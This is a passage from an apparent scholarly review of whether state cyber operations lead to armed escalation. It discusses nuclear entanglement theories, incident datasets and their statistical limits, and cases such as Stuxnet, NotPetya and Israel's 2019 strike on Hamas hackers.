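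Forensic clues may help the defender judge whether an intruder is spying or planning sabotage, but they rarely settle the question. An intruder in a power station's control system is more likely to be a saboteur than one in a foreign ministry's email, for example, but a spy can become a saboteur without the victim noticing any change. A promise that an intrusion is "only espionage" therefore gives the defender little reassurance. The intruder also has a good reason not to make one, since admitting to the intrusion would help the defender remove it.

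*Cyber-Operations and the Misunderstood Doomsday Machine* (Buchanan, 2017) rejects Rovner's claim that states can use cyber capabilities publicly with little blowback.

### A crisis between the United States and China

Buchanan and Cunningham apply the dilemma to a future crisis between the United States and China. Their scenario begins months or years earlier, when each country breaks into networks it would want to attack in a war, such as those of a regional military command. Then an incident starts the crisis, perhaps a collision between two military aircraft. Both governments expect trouble and search their networks more carefully, which makes them more likely to discover old intrusions when the discovery is most dangerous.

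A government in this position would want to identify the intruder and clean the network, but this takes time. If it fears that an attack could soon disable its forces, it has a reason to use them while they still work. It might hit back through computer networks or with missiles.

Several things could push its leaders towards the worst interpretation. The crisis has made them suspicious of their rival. Surprise may make them angry, and anger tends to make people accept more risk, although fear tends to make them more cautious. The leaders may also not know how common such intrusions are. Specialists who deal with foreign intruders all the time might find this one unremarkable, but they might not be present when the leaders decide how to respond.

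Leaders might instead decide that the intrusion is mostly an empty threat, since most cyberattacks have done limited damage. They might also take it seriously but hold back because the dispute isn't worth a war or because they would lose one. Buchanan and Cunningham add that a government with existing political or military reasons to fight might use the discovery as an opportunity to escalate deliberately, in which case the intrusion would be only part of the cause.

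The two countries had not been through a military crisis since they developed offensive cyber forces in the mid-2000s, so Buchanan and Cunningham turned to older American cases and to documents from both sides. In 1998, during tensions with Iraq, the US military discovered intruders in its logistics and communications networks. John Campbell, a general on the Joint Staff, worried that they could disrupt a deployment. The intruders in this case, which the Americans called Solar Sunrise, turned out to be three teenagers and their 20-year-old mentor. In another case, called Moonlight Maze, Russian hackers penetrated unclassified American networks in 1998 and 1999. The deputy defense secretary, John Hamre, told Congress that the country was "in the middle of a cyber war."

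In both cases, senior officials treated an intrusion as a possible prelude to an attack, as the theory predicts. But neither discovery led the United States to use force. Moonlight Maze is weak evidence about crises, since the United States and Russia weren't in one.

The documents are just as ambiguous. In 2012, President Barack Obama signed a secret directive that required presidential approval for any cyber operation likely to have serious consequences, even one meant to gather intelligence, which suggests that American officials understood the risk. In 2018, the Trump administration gave commanders more freedom, apparently because it thought the risk was manageable. In China, a 2013 book by the Academy of Military Science said that spying could turn into an attack at the press of a key. It also said the chance of cyber reconnaissance causing a crisis or a war was "not high," without reconciling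 the two statements.

Buchanan and Cunningham think it more likely that Chinese military writers haven't thought much about the danger than that they considered it and found it small. They worry that China would misread American intrusions and fail to see how its own might look to the United States. In 2020, the two countries had a general defense hotline, but no hotline for cyber crises and no official talks on military cyber operations.

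Some Chinese experts agree with the optimists. Liu Yangyue, of China's National University of Defense Technology, uses the same incident data as Western researchers to argue that states under cyberattack don't always assume the worst. Buchanan and Cunningham accept that the US and Chinese militaries may both regard intrusions as normal and plan to fight without some of their networks.

They conclude that the evidence doesn't clearly support the fear of inadvertent escalation, but it doesn't show that the danger is a myth either. They also suggest that the past calm may have had little to do with cyber weapons. China had good reason not to start a conventional war with the United States because it would have been at a severe disadvantage, but that reason gets weaker as its forces improve.

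### Why dependence on networks could reward a first strike

In a 2019 article, Jacquelyn Schneider, a political scientist at Stanford's Hoover Institution, described a "capability/vulnerability paradox." Armed forces that use networks to find targets and coordinate their units can fight much better than forces that don't. But they come to depend on those networks and lose much of their advantage if the networks fail.

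The enemy of a highly networked military therefore has a strong reason to attack its networks at the start of a war. The networked military knows this, so it has a reason to strike while its networks still work. Either side could strike first without wanting a war if it thinks that war is likely and that whoever waits will be worse off. In Buchanan and Cunningham's scenario, the weaker side might fear losing the few weapons that could save it from defeat, while the stronger side might fear losing the advanced systems that would bring a decisive victory.

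James Miller, formerly the third-ranking official at the Pentagon, told Healey and Jervis that the incentives to begin a war with a major attack in cyberspace and outer space "are enormous." Healey and Jervis also see a parallel with the early Cold War, when the United States planned to base nuclear bombers close to the Soviet Union. The strategist Albert Wohlstetter warned that the bombers would be terrifying and easy to destroy, which would tempt the Soviets to strike early in a crisis. A country that boasts about its hackers but neglects its defences may similarly tempt its rivals to strike early.

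The containment school answers that the first strike might not work. If cyber operations are as slow to prepare and as unpredictable as Borghard and Lonergan argued, a state that struck first would start a war for an uncertain advantage. Gartzke and Lindsay (2016), in *Thermonuclear Cyberwar*, also raise the possibility that attacks on sensors and communications would make ordinary offensives harder, which would help defenders and make war less likely.

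This reply is convincing while cyberattacks remain unreliable, but it would be less convincing if attackers could count on them. Militaries can also reduce the temptation by making sure they can still fight when their networks fail.

### Three ways to misread an attack on nuclear forces

A state that fears for its nuclear forces may make much more dangerous decisions than one that fears for its supply lines. Nuclear forces depend on radars and satellites to warn of an attack, and on communications systems to carry orders. Conventional forces often use the same systems, an overlap that strategists call entanglement. Acton (2020), in *Cyber Warfare & Inadvertent Escalation*, notes that several US communications and early-warning systems serve both nuclear and conventional forces. Every nuclear-armed state except Britain also has missiles, aircraft or other delivery systems that can carry either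 nuclear or conventional weapons.

Acton describes three ways in which a state could wrongly conclude that a rival was attacking its nuclear forces through computer networks:

- It could mistake espionage for an attack. The rival might only be watching for signs of a nuclear launch, which is a defensive thing to do.
- Malware meant for conventional forces could spread into nuclear systems by accident.
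- It could blame the wrong country. China, Russia and North Korea all have reasons to break into American nuclear networks, so the United States might find one country's malware during a crisis with another.

Solar Sunrise was a mistake of the last kind, although it didn't involve nuclear forces. Acton writes that the United States was preparing to bomb Iraq at the time, and that officials "assumed" Iraq was behind the intrusion.

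The likely response depends on which country makes the mistake. China or Russia might fear an imminent US attack on its nuclear weapons, and threaten to use them, or use them, before they were destroyed. The United States is more confident that its weapons would survive. But its missile defences use data from its early-warning system, so it might take interference with that system as a sign that Russia was about to launch a nuclear attack. Its official policy in 2018 explicitly left open a nuclear response to a non-nuclear attack on such systems.

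A state could make this mistake even if nobody had broken into its networks. If a radar wrongly shows incoming missiles, the error becomes obvious when none arrive. A state gets no similar proof that its computers are free of hidden malware, and in a crisis it might blame an enemy for a fault in an old component. Fear of malware could also change how it manages its weapons in peacetime. For example, it might let lower-ranking officers launch them in case its leaders are cut off, which would increase the risk of an unauthorised launch.

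The danger in Acton's argument comes from what the victim believes, so it can remain even if cyberattacks on nuclear systems are difficult or have only temporary effects. Optimists can reply that nuclear networks are among the best protected in the world. Lindsay (2019), in *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Weapons*, thinks that most nuclear-armed states have some ability to penetrate a rival's nuclear command, but that remote access is difficult in practice. Acton himself thinks a cyberattack would at best be a "pause button," not a permanent "kill switch." But experts in the victim's country may disagree about how vulnerable its forces are. Three Russian specialists, one of them a former general in the nuclear missile forces, wrote that Russia's strategic command systems were probably not vulnerable to cyberattack. At about the same time, another prominent Russian scholar called cyber weapons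 probably the most dangerous of the new non-nuclear threats to nuclear forces.

### Attacks that the victim doesn't notice

Acton mostly worries about a victim that finds something and misreads it. Gartzke and Lindsay worry more about a victim that finds nothing.

Nuclear deterrence works partly because states can show their weapons to their enemies. The Soviet Union paraded its missiles through Red Square, and knowing about them did little to help anyone stop them. By contrast, a victim that learns about a cyber operation can usually defend against it.

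Suppose that a state secretly disables part of its rival's nuclear command before a crisis. It now sees less need to back down. The rival still thinks that its weapons work, so it won't back down either. The attacker could clear up the misunderstanding by revealing what it had done, but the rival would then repair the damage. Gartzke and Lindsay call this the cyber commitment problem. They work out what might happen in a nuclear crisis according to whether an attack has succeeded and what the target knows:

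| What the target finds | No successful attack | Successful attack |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Deterrence holds | War becomes more likely, because the two sides disagree about who is stronger |
| An intrusion it can't repair | The rival can bluff, but the target may strike before it loses its weapons | The attacker can demand concessions, but the target may strike before it loses its weapons |
| An intrusion it repairs, or thinks it has repaired | Mistrust grows | Mistrust grows |

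They think the danger is greatest when a country with excellent hackers faces a much weaker nuclear state, as the United States does with North Korea. The stronger country would be strongly tempted to secretly disable the small arsenal in case deterrence failed, but doing so would make deterrence more likely to fail.

Some evidence suggests that governments have wanted to interfere with an enemy's military communications. Documents that an East German intelligence officer obtained during the Cold War describe an American programme called Canopy Wing. It included plans to block Soviet communications just before an attack, and to use computer-simulated voices to send false orders to Soviet submarines.

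This argument carries extra weight because it comes from sceptics of cyberwar. Gartzke and Lindsay call nuclear command "a big exception" to their general scepticism, and Lindsay, like Rovner, sees cyber rivalry as an intelligence contest. But this exception mainly concerns how bad the outcome could be. Gartzke and Lindsay think nuclear crises are rare and that hacking adds only slightly to a very small risk. They also note that a state might settle the dispute instead of fighting if it discovers that its nuclear command is compromised.

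### How the layout of a network changes the risk

Schneider (2026) argues in *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Stability* that researchers on both sides have paid too little attention to how nuclear networks are built, and that the dangers depend on a network's layout.

One danger is a centralised network, which sends everything through a few large hubs. This makes it efficient and easy to control, but an attacker that disables one hub may cripple the whole system. An attacker confident of this may be tempted to launch a deliberate nuclear strike while its rival is blind or unable to respond. The temptation is greater when the nuclear network is separate from the conventional one, because the attacker can be surer of what it is hitting.

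Entanglement, where nuclear and conventional forces share a network, creates a different problem. An enemy might attack a shared hub in a conventional war and unintentionally threaten the nuclear forces that rely on it. Spreading the network over many small nodes makes each one less important, but if both forces still share them, the system becomes so complicated that accidents are more likely.

Building separate networks, the obvious solution to entanglement, could therefore make a deliberate strike more attractive. Schneider thinks the network most resistant to cyberattack would be separate and spread out, with many routes between its nodes. It would also be the least efficient and most expensive.

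Schneider worries most about attacks on trust in data. An attacker might leave all the machines running but change some of the information they display. Once operators notice a few false readings, they may stop trusting the true ones. If nuclear forces were already on high alert, this confusion could lead to an accidental launch. She considers these attacks more likely than a successful attack on a command centre, which would be extremely difficult but would create the strongest temptation to strike first.

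Her argument consists of predictions from network theory, which outsiders can't check against real nuclear command systems because governments keep their layout secret. She also reports evidence against it. In past false alarms, and in a nuclear wargame with 580 players that she helped run, people were very reluctant to act on warnings that might be wrong. She concludes that cyber operations probably won't have "the Armageddon effects" that many people fear.

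That reluctance is a good reason to worry less about much of what Acton and Schneider describe, since those dangers mostly involve someone acting on bad information. It is less reassuring about Gartzke and Lindsay's worst case, in which the victim receives no warning to doubt.

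## What datasets of state cyber incidents show about armed responses

Outsiders can't inspect a nuclear command network, but they can learn a good deal about ordinary hacking between states from reports by officials, journalists and security companies. The political scientists Brandon Valeriano and Ryan Maness have been compiling such reports into a dataset since 2010. Few researchers dispute their main finding, that rivals rarely retaliate forcefully. Researchers do disagree about how rare armed responses are, and about how much they can infer from the dataset about an attack worse than any it contains.

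### How the dyadic dataset works

The Dyadic Cyber Incident and Campaign Dataset covers hacking between pairs of states with a recent history of hostility. Valeriano and Maness (2018) explain the rules for an early version in *How We Stopped Worrying about Cyber Doom and Started Collecting Data*. They took the pairs from two existing lists of rivalries and searched public sources for cyber operations within each pair. The attacker had to be a government or someone acting with a government's approval. The target could be a government body, or a private one that matters to national security, such as a power company, a defence contractor or a major news organisation. At least two sources had to support blaming the state. They waited a year or more before coding each year's incidents, because identifying the attacker can take months.

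A single incident in the data may include thousands of separate break-ins, and several incidents may form a larger "dispute". Stuxnet, for example, is one incident in a dispute that also includes two spying operations, Duqu and Flame.

Coders rate each incident's severity from one to ten. A one is probing of a network, and a ten is mass death as a direct result of a cyber incident. Scores of seven and above are for sustained damage to a whole country or for deaths.

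Version 2.0 of the dataset, which Maness, Valeriano and three colleagues described in a 2022 article for West Point's Modern War Institute, contains 433 incidents from 2000 to 2020. Of these, 61% were espionage, 28% disruption and 10.7% degradation. There were 115 incidents at level four, a few at five or six, and none higher. The number of level-four incidents had more than doubled since the previous version, but it is hard to say how much of the increase came from worse attacks rather than from a longer period and a more thorough search.

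The top four grades of the scale are therefore empty. The attacks Panetta described in 2012, with derailed trains and poisoned water, would belong there. The dataset is good evidence about the hacking states actually do, but it has no example of the attacks people fear most.

### How often rivals reply, and how strongly

Valeriano and Maness published their first results in a 2014 article and a 2015 book, *Cyber War versus Cyber Realities*. They found 111 incidents between 2001 and 2011. In *Avoiding Escalation in Cyberspace*, they report finding no retaliation by the victim in 78% of cases. Seventeen incidents, or 15%, drew a cyber reply, and only two of those replies were more severe than the original attack. Another seven drew what Valeriano and Maness call a "conventional" response.

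Valeriano and Benjamin Jensen repeated the exercise in a 2019 paper for the Cato Institute, using 272 operations from 2000 to 2016. Of these, 89 (33%) drew a cyber response within a year. In 54 of those cases the response was minor, such as defacing a website. Twenty-five of the other 35 involved American operations against Russian and Chinese hackers who had repeatedly attacked the United States. Most responses were no more severe than the original attack.

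The share of incidents with a cyber reply more than doubled between the two studies, from 15% to 33%. States may have started replying more often, or the researchers may have become better at finding replies. The one-year window may also inflate the number, because two countries that hack each other constantly will usually do something within twelve months that looks like a reply. So the reply rate isn't very reliable. The finding that replies are mild seems more reliable, since mistaking an unrelated operation for a reply wouldn't change how much damage that operation did.

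Only 11 of the 272 operations seem to have won even a temporary political concession, and in all 11 the attacker also applied other pressure, such as sanctions or military threats. In version 2.0 of the dataset, the share that won a concession fell to 2.8%. Valeriano and Jensen conclude that cyberattacks neither provoke nor deter further attacks.

None of this directly answers the question about armed force. Valeriano and Maness (2014), in *Cyber Spillover*, came closer by comparing 110 of their incidents with a standard list of militarized interstate disputes, in which one state threatens, displays or uses force against another. Only three incidents had a connection to such a dispute:

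- Russian hackers attacked Georgian websites around the time of the 2008 war between the two countries.
- China and Japan hacked each other during displays of force over territory in the East China Sea.
- The Syrian government defaced the US State Department's website after the American ambassador visited the besieged city of Hama. Syrian forces then increased their violence in the city.

Georgia is the only case in which the hacking came before the dispute. Even there, the hackers were on the same side as the invading army, so the war wasn't retaliation for the hacking. In Hama, too, the government that had done the hacking carried out the violence, and it did so against Syrians, not Americans.

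### Whether the number of armed replies is really zero

The early data include seven "conventional" responses. If "conventional" meant military, 6% of incidents would have led to an armed reply, and much of the optimists' case would fail.

It almost certainly didn't mean military reprisals. Valeriano and Maness's 2018 article gives targeted economic sanctions as an example of "conventional foreign policy tactics", and the Cato paper's examples of responses outside computer networks are sanctions and criminal charges. The spillover study covered nearly the same incidents and would have picked up seven military reprisals if they had happened. It found three disputes, none of which was a reprisal by the victim.

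For the years after 2011, Healey and Jervis (2020) also knew of no case in which one state answered another's hacking with armed force. Israel's strike on Hamas hackers doesn't belong in a dataset of rival states, because Hamas is not a state. Zero therefore looks like the right number for 2000 to 2020, if it counts only *known* armed replies by one state to another state's hacking.

### How much a zero can prove

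Suppose that every incident has the same chance, p, of leading to an armed reply, and that the incidents are independent of one another. The chance of getting through n incidents without any armed reply is then (1 − p)^n. If p were large, a long quiet record would require a lot of luck. A common convention is to rule out any value of p that would require luck of less than one in twenty. The largest value that survives is the one for which (1 − p)^n equals 0.05, which gives an upper bound of

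p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

When n is large, this bound is close to 3 divided by n. The table gives the bound for several groups of incidents, and the last column shows how it would change if researchers had missed one armed reply.

| Group of incidents | n | Upper bound with no armed reply | Upper bound with one missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| All incidents in version 2.0 | 433 | 0.7% | 1.1% |
| Incidents at severity four | 115 | 2.6% | 4.1% |
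| Degradations | about 46 | 6% | 10% |
| Very severe incidents, if there were ten | 10 | 26% | 39% |

The 0.7% figure is an average over a list that consists mostly of spying, which nobody expected governments to answer with force. For destructive attacks, the relevant figure is 6%. The dataset has about two degradations a year, so a 6% risk would mean an armed response roughly every seven or eight years. Twenty-one years without one isn't quite enough to rule out a risk that high.

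Too few very severe attacks are on record to show that such attacks rarely lead to an armed reply. Ten cases without an armed reply are still compatible with a one-in-four chance of one each time. To conclude with 95% confidence that the chance is below 1%, researchers would need 299 very severe attacks in a row with no armed reply.

The 6% figure is an upper bound rather than a best guess, and a count of zero armed responses is also consistent with a true risk of zero. Someone who already has good reason to think that states don't bomb each other over hacking can reasonably believe that the risk is far below 6%. But that belief would rest mostly on an explanation of why states hold back, such as weak tools or the habits of spying, and only partly on the count.

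### Related, hidden and missing incidents

The formula wrongly treats the 433 incidents as separate tests. In a roundtable on the 2015 book (Choucri, Burton and colleagues, 2016), Paul Diehl, who studies the causes of war, noted that the book examined 126 pairs of rivals but found incidents in only 20. The most active pair was the United States and China. If Washington has decided not to answer Chinese spying with force, each further Chinese theft adds little evidence about whether cyber incidents lead to armed responses.

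In the extreme case, each pair would have one settled way of responding, and researchers would effectively have only 20 observations. The upper bound would then be 14%, even for an ordinary incident. This is surely too pessimistic, since governments change their minds and incidents differ. The right figure lies somewhere between 0.7% and 14%.

Diehl's bigger complaint was that unreported incidents were missing. One study had counted 160 successful cyberattacks a week on American companies in 2014, so Diehl doubted that rival states had carried out only about a hundred in a decade. Failed attacks are especially likely to be missing, and so are attacks between small countries outside the West, which get less news coverage. Valeriano and Maness reply that most incidents are hidden at first, but enough of them eventually come to light to give researchers a representative sample. Diehl saw little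 reason to think that the reported incidents resemble the rest.

Secret incidents missing from the datasets affect estimates of armed responses less than one might expect, and mostly make the risk look higher than it is. Including a secret intrusion that drew no armed response would add to the number of incidents but not to the number of armed responses, which would lower the upper bound on the risk. The datasets are also less likely to miss an armed response than an intrusion, because missiles are much harder to hide than malware.

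Hidden motives are more worrying, because a government that has suffered a humiliating hack might bomb its rival a month later and cite something else, such as a border incident, to avoid admitting what it lost. The bombing would be widely known but not connected to the hack. A victim could also respond with a covert killing or an unexplained explosion. The last column of the table shows that even one missed case would raise the bounds by half or more.

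Jon Lindsay, another reviewer in the roundtable, criticised the restriction to rivals. Nazli Choucri, who introduced the discussion, thought the restriction would hide much of what drives cyber conflict, because non-state groups matter so much in it.

### How the answer depends on the coding rules

Other databases have broader inclusion criteria and much larger totals. *Security through Obfuscation*, by Harnisch and Zettl-Schabath, presents HD-CY.CON, a Heidelberg University dataset that includes non-state attackers. Its successor, the European Repository of Cyber Incidents (EuRepoC), draws on more than 220 sources and publishes its data as the *Global Dataset of Cyber Incidents*. The largest collection, described by Harry, Entrikin and Lucyshyn in *The University of Maryland's Cyber Events Database 2.0*, combines automated news searches with human coding.

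| Database | Period | Entries | Attackers included |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dyadic dataset, version 2.0 | 2000–2020 | 433 | Rival states and those acting for them |
| HD-CY.CON | 2000–2019 | 1,265 | States and others |
| EuRepoC, version 1.3 | 2000–2024 | 3,416 | States and others |
| Maryland database, version 2.0 | 2014–February 2026 | 16,382 | States and others |

HD-CY.CON has almost three times as many entries as the dyadic dataset for nearly the same years. Putting 3,416 or 16,382 into the upper-bound formula would give a misleadingly low estimate of the risk, because the extra entries include many attacks by criminals and activists, which were unlikely to start a war. No one has shown that there were zero armed replies under these wider rules either, and the strike on Hamas suggests there was at least one.

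A smaller list with strict rules and firmer attribution may still be more useful than a long one, because studying retaliation requires knowing who attacked whom. Valeriano and Maness examined a tracker run by the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, and found that 74% of its entries left some doubt about whether a state was responsible. In most of these, the column for the responsible group was blank, and in others it held phrases like "believed to be".

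The definition of escalation makes an even bigger difference. *Operationalizing cyber conflict escalation* (Arfaoui, Engebretson and Harrath, 2026) coded 54 well-documented hacking campaigns from 2007 to 2025 for operational impact, ties to a state, connection to a crisis and continuation over time. It labelled 33 of them escalatory, or 69% of the 48 that qualified as conflict.

This finding is compatible with Valeriano and Maness's, because a campaign can meet the new definition of escalation without any armed force. Arfaoui and colleagues say they find more escalation than earlier researchers because they look below the level of armed conflict. Their two coders agreed on the labels almost every time, so the rules are clear. That agreement doesn't settle whether a sustained and damaging campaign during a crisis should count as escalation. RAND's definition, which is based on thresholds,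 would require more than that.

### Whether violence rises after a cyberattack

When motives are hidden, researchers can look at timing instead. If hacking provokes force, violence should tend to rise after cyberattacks, whatever reasons the fighters give.

In *Invisible Digital Front*, Kostyuk and Zhukov (2017) studied the war that began in eastern Ukraine in 2014. They collected data on 1,841 cyberattacks and 26,289 acts of violence, then counted the daily acts of violence by the Ukrainian government and by pro-Russian rebels, and the daily cyberattacks in support of each side. They kept only events reported by more than one source. They also interviewed hackers and security experts.

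They then fitted a vector autoregression, a statistical model that predicts each day's counts from the recent values of all four. It also allowed for elections, ceasefires and holidays, since hackers like to attack on holidays. They mainly wanted to see whether cyberattacks could coerce an enemy into fighting less. But the model would also show whether cyberattacks provoked more fighting, because if they did, a burst of hacking by one side would predict more violence by the other.

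Neither side's cyberattacks reliably predicted the other side's violence. Kostyuk and Zhukov used a Granger test, which checks whether the past of one series improves a forecast of another beyond what the second series' own past provides. Pro-rebel cyberattacks didn't help to forecast government violence (p = 0.76), and pro-Ukrainian cyberattacks didn't reliably help to forecast rebel violence (p = 0.23). Here p is the probability that a link at least that strong would appear by chance if there were no real link, and researchers usually want it below 0.05. The two sides' hackers didn't seem to respond to each other either.

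By contrast, physical attacks by rebels strongly predicted physical attacks by the government over the next few days, and government attacks predicted rebel ones. This shows that the method can detect retaliation where it exists. After a month, surges in government operations explained about 12% of the variation in rebel violence, while neither side's cyberattacks explained more than about 2% of the variation in either side's violence.

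Kostyuk and Zhukov report that their results held up when they used only Russian or only Ukrainian news sources, or a longer period. But in their table of checks, some of the Granger tests over the longer period do show links between cyberattacks and fighting. With so many tests, a few links would probably turn up by chance, but "no effect" slightly overstates the results in the table.

The attacks were also small. One volunteer group, the Ukrainian Cyber Forces, accounted for 76% of them, and much of the hacking was flooding websites with traffic or breaking into security cameras. The group's founder said that Ukraine's security service had turned down offers of cooperation. It's not surprising that artillery commanders ignored such attacks. And since the two sides were already at war, we can't tell from the study whether hacking would lead states at peace to start fighting.

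They found much the same in Syria, using data on 682 cyberattacks and 9,282 acts of violence between 2011 and 2016. They are more cautious about that result because many forces were fighting there and the model included only the government and its main opponents. They also had no data from a war between major powers, which would have involved better hackers.

### Newer comparisons of hacking and violence

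*Visualizing Hybrid Threat Dynamics* (Clipea, 2026) compared 2,250 cyber incidents from EuRepoC with about 1.5 million events from ACLED, a database of political violence and protest, from January 2020 to April 2025. Worldwide, months with more cyber incidents tended to have more physical conflict, with a correlation of about 0.59, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship. The correlation was strongest for air strikes, drone strikes and explosions, at 0.68, and nearly absent for protests.

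This correlation is weak evidence that cyber operations lead to armed conflict. Both series rose over the period, and any two series that rise together will correlate. Worldwide totals also don't show whether an armed attack was a response to a hack, because they would match a hack in Taiwan with a drone strike in Sudan. Clipea doesn't claim that hacking caused the violence, and the analysis doesn't control for other causes.

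The link mostly disappears within individual countries. The correlation between cyberattacks on a country and conflict inside it was 0.04 for Ukraine and −0.21 for the United States. These figures aren't a good test of retaliation, however, because they count conflict where it happens. If the United States bombed a country that had hacked it, the explosions would appear under the bombed country.

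Clipea's figures for the attackers are more relevant to armed retaliation. If victims were responding with force, a country's hacking should correlate with violence on its own soil. The correlations were −0.04 for China, 0.02 for Russia and −0.19 for North Korea, but 0.45 for Iran. Clipea suggests that the regional war may have increased both hacking by Iran and violence within it. That is plausible, and the violence figures also include protests. Still, a closer study of dates and targets would be most useful for Iran.

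Clipea also describes a 2025 network analysis of rival states between 2000 and 2014. The analysis found that the same pair of rivals rarely used both hacking and physical force against each other, and that force was far more common than hacking. Russia used both about equally, the United States relied more on force, and China relied more on hacking. The rare overlap is consistent with hacking and fighting being largely separate, but the analysis doesn't show which came first when a pair did both.

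Some researchers think the separation between cyber operations and physical fighting has weakened since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. Clipea cites a study by Stéphane Duguin and Pavlina Pavlova, who recorded 1,998 cyberattacks and operations by May 2023 and concluded that armies now coordinate them with physical offensives. That would revise Kostyuk and Zhukov's account of hackers working in isolation. But an army's combined use of hacking and shelling isn't evidence that its enemy shells back because of the hacking.

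### The selection effect

Better data on how states respond still wouldn't remove the selection effect, because attackers presumably avoid operations that they think would provoke an armed response.

Suppose one in ten of the cyber operations a government could launch would bring an armed reply, but its advisers recognise all of these and talk it out of them. None of the operations it launched would then bring an armed reply. After 433 operations the formula would give a risk below 0.7%, and after 4,000 a risk below 0.1%, but the risk from an operation chosen at random from all those it could launch would still be 10%.

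The upper bound therefore measures how often attackers misjudge their victims, rather than how dangerous cyberattacks are in general. Read that way, the record is still fairly reassuring. States have launched hundreds of operations against their rivals and, as far as anyone knows, have never misjudged a victim badly enough to provoke an armed response. That should continue as long as the same governments make the same kind of choice in similar conditions. The record is much less reassuring about inexperienced attackers, crises in which the victim's limits have changed, or malware that gets out of control.

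Valeriano and Maness argue that states avoid extreme cyberattacks partly because they fear military retaliation. Lindsay pointed out in the roundtable that this is hard to reconcile with their scepticism about deterrence. If they are right that attackers hold back because they expect a violent response to anything worse, the lack of violent responses in the record shows that the threat is working. A state that concluded from the same record that the threat was empty could be making a terrible mistake.

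Some evidence suggests that attackers do choose in this way. Valeriano and Maness cite a study by Jacob Mauslein, who found that rivals were less likely to hack each other because of the risk of escalation. Another study, by Allison Pytlak and George Mitchell, found that the presence of nuclear weapons best predicted which rivals hacked each other. If so, many of the incidents come from pairs of states with an unusually strong reason not to fight, and the rarity of armed responses may be due as much to nuclear weapons as to anything about hacking. *Preparing the Cyber Battlefield* raises a related doubt about whether the statistical findings would apply to a crisis between the United States and China.

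### What data would settle the point

The simplest improvement to these datasets would be to record armed responses directly. For each incident, coders would note any use of force by the victim over the following year, who it hit, what reason the victim gave and how strong the evidence was linking it to the incident. They would include covert violence and strikes on non-state hackers, but mark them separately so that readers could apply their own definition of an armed response. EuRepoC already publishes a version of its data arranged by pairs of states, which would be a good starting point.

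Rivals such as Israel and Iran use force against each other for many reasons, so researchers would also need to check whether they do so more in the weeks after a victim discovers a serious hack than in similar weeks without one. The date of discovery matters more than the date of the attack, because states don't retaliate for intrusions they haven't noticed. Clipea warns that databases often give only one date for an incident, even when the operation lasted months.

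Studying accidental victims could reduce the selection effect. When malware spreads beyond its target, the attacker hasn't chosen the additional victims because it expected a mild response, so their responses are more representative of how states react to damage. But governments may forgive an accident more easily than a deliberate attack, which weakens the test.

The best evidence would come from government archives. Records of cyber operations that leaders rejected because they feared an armed response would show how strong the selection effect is. Records of victims' meetings would show how often leaders seriously considered force and what stopped them. Researchers would learn more about the danger from ten such near misses than from another thousand cases of stolen files. *Introduction* (Baram, Vićić and Gartzke, 2025) describes real progress in measuring cyber conflict but many remaining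 obstacles. Secrecy is an obvious one. Until those archives open, researchers have to rely on the few cases where something is publicly known about what leaders considered.

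## Cases in which force followed, or was considered after, a cyber operation

A case would show that a cyberattack had started a war only if the cyber operation was the reason for the force, the attacker was a state, and the two sides weren't already fighting. No known case meets all three conditions. Several come close in some respect, and most of the recent ones are from the war that the United States and Israel began against Iran in February 2026.

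### The strikes on hackers in 2015 and 2019

Junaid Hussain, a hacker from Birmingham in England, went to prison in 2012 for stealing private details of the former prime minister Tony Blair, and later joined Islamic State in Syria. In August 2015 he published names and contact details, stolen by another hacker from a company's server, of about 1,300 American military and government employees. An American drone strike killed Hussain in Raqqa about two weeks later.

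The stolen list was probably part of the reason for the strike, but American officials also accused Hussain of recruiting people online to carry out attacks in the West. Three days earlier, a British drone had killed Reyaad Khan, another British recruiter in Raqqa, who was not known as a hacker. So Hussain might well have become a target even if he had never hacked anything. Islamic State was not a recognised state, and the United States had already been bombing it in Syria for eleven months.

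Israel's strike on Hamas is better evidence that hacking can be the reason for using force. Over a weekend in early May 2019, Hamas and its allies fired hundreds of rockets at Israel from Gaza, and Israel bombed hundreds of targets there. One was a building where, according to the Israeli military, Hamas's hackers worked. The military said it bombed the building after stopping an attempt by Hamas to attack Israeli targets through computer networks.

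Israel would probably not have bombed that building if nobody in it had been hacking. But the cyberattack had already failed, so Israel didn't need the bomb to stop it. Bombing the building also added little risk, because Hamas was already firing rockets and one more strike was unlikely to change that. A government considering whether to bomb a state with which it is at peace faces a much harder decision, so the strike on Hamas is weak evidence of how it would choose.

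### Severe attacks that drew no armed reply

The most serious cyberattacks on states outside all-out war have led to sanctions, criminal charges, expulsions and more hacking. The table covers five of the best known.

| Attack | Attacker | Already fighting? | Harm | Known response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stuxnet, discovered in 2010 | United States and Israel | Not openly | Wrecked about 1,000 Iranian centrifuges | Iran expanded its hacking forces |
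| Ukrainian power grid, 2015 and 2016 | Russia | Yes, in eastern Ukraine | Cut power to about 225,000 customers in 2015 and to part of Kyiv in 2016 | No separate military reply |
| NotPetya, 2017 | Russia | With Ukraine, but not with other victims | Destroyed data in many countries | Public blame, sanctions and criminal charges |
| Albanian government, 2022 | Iran | No | Shut down public services; hackers also leaked data | Albania broke off diplomatic relations |
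| Polish power system, 2025 | Russia, according to Polish officials | No | Failed to cause the blackouts it aimed for | No known armed reply |

Iran did not respond with force to Stuxnet, which looks like the attack most likely to have provoked it. Two states had damaged expensive machinery in a programme that Iran's leaders considered vital. But the malware made the centrifuges fail in ways that resembled faulty parts or careless work, so for some time Iran didn't know it had been attacked. By the time outside experts had identified the code and journalists had traced it to the United States and Israel, Iran had largely repaired the damage, and it would have faced two much stronger opponents in a war.

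It is also hard to rule out that Stuxnet had violent consequences. In February 2012 attackers planted bombs on Israeli diplomatic cars in India and Georgia, and Israel blamed Iran. Most observers saw the bombings as revenge for the murders of Iranian nuclear scientists. Anger about Stuxnet may have added to the motive, but outsiders can't separate the two. Anyone counting armed responses to hacking has to leave such a case out, even though hacking may have played a part.

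The blackouts in Ukraine are weaker evidence of restraint than they appear. Ukraine was already fighting Russian-backed forces and, at times, Russian troops. It was losing, or at best holding on. Bombing Russia over a six-hour power cut would have risked a much larger war. Ukraine would probably not have bombed Russia over a small missile strike either.

NotPetya reached countries that could have responded with force. The American and British governments publicly blamed Russia in February 2018, eight months after the attack. By then public anger had had time to fade, and a military response would have been harder to present as self-defence. The United States imposed sanctions in March 2018, and in 2020 it charged six Russian military intelligence officers over NotPetya and other operations.

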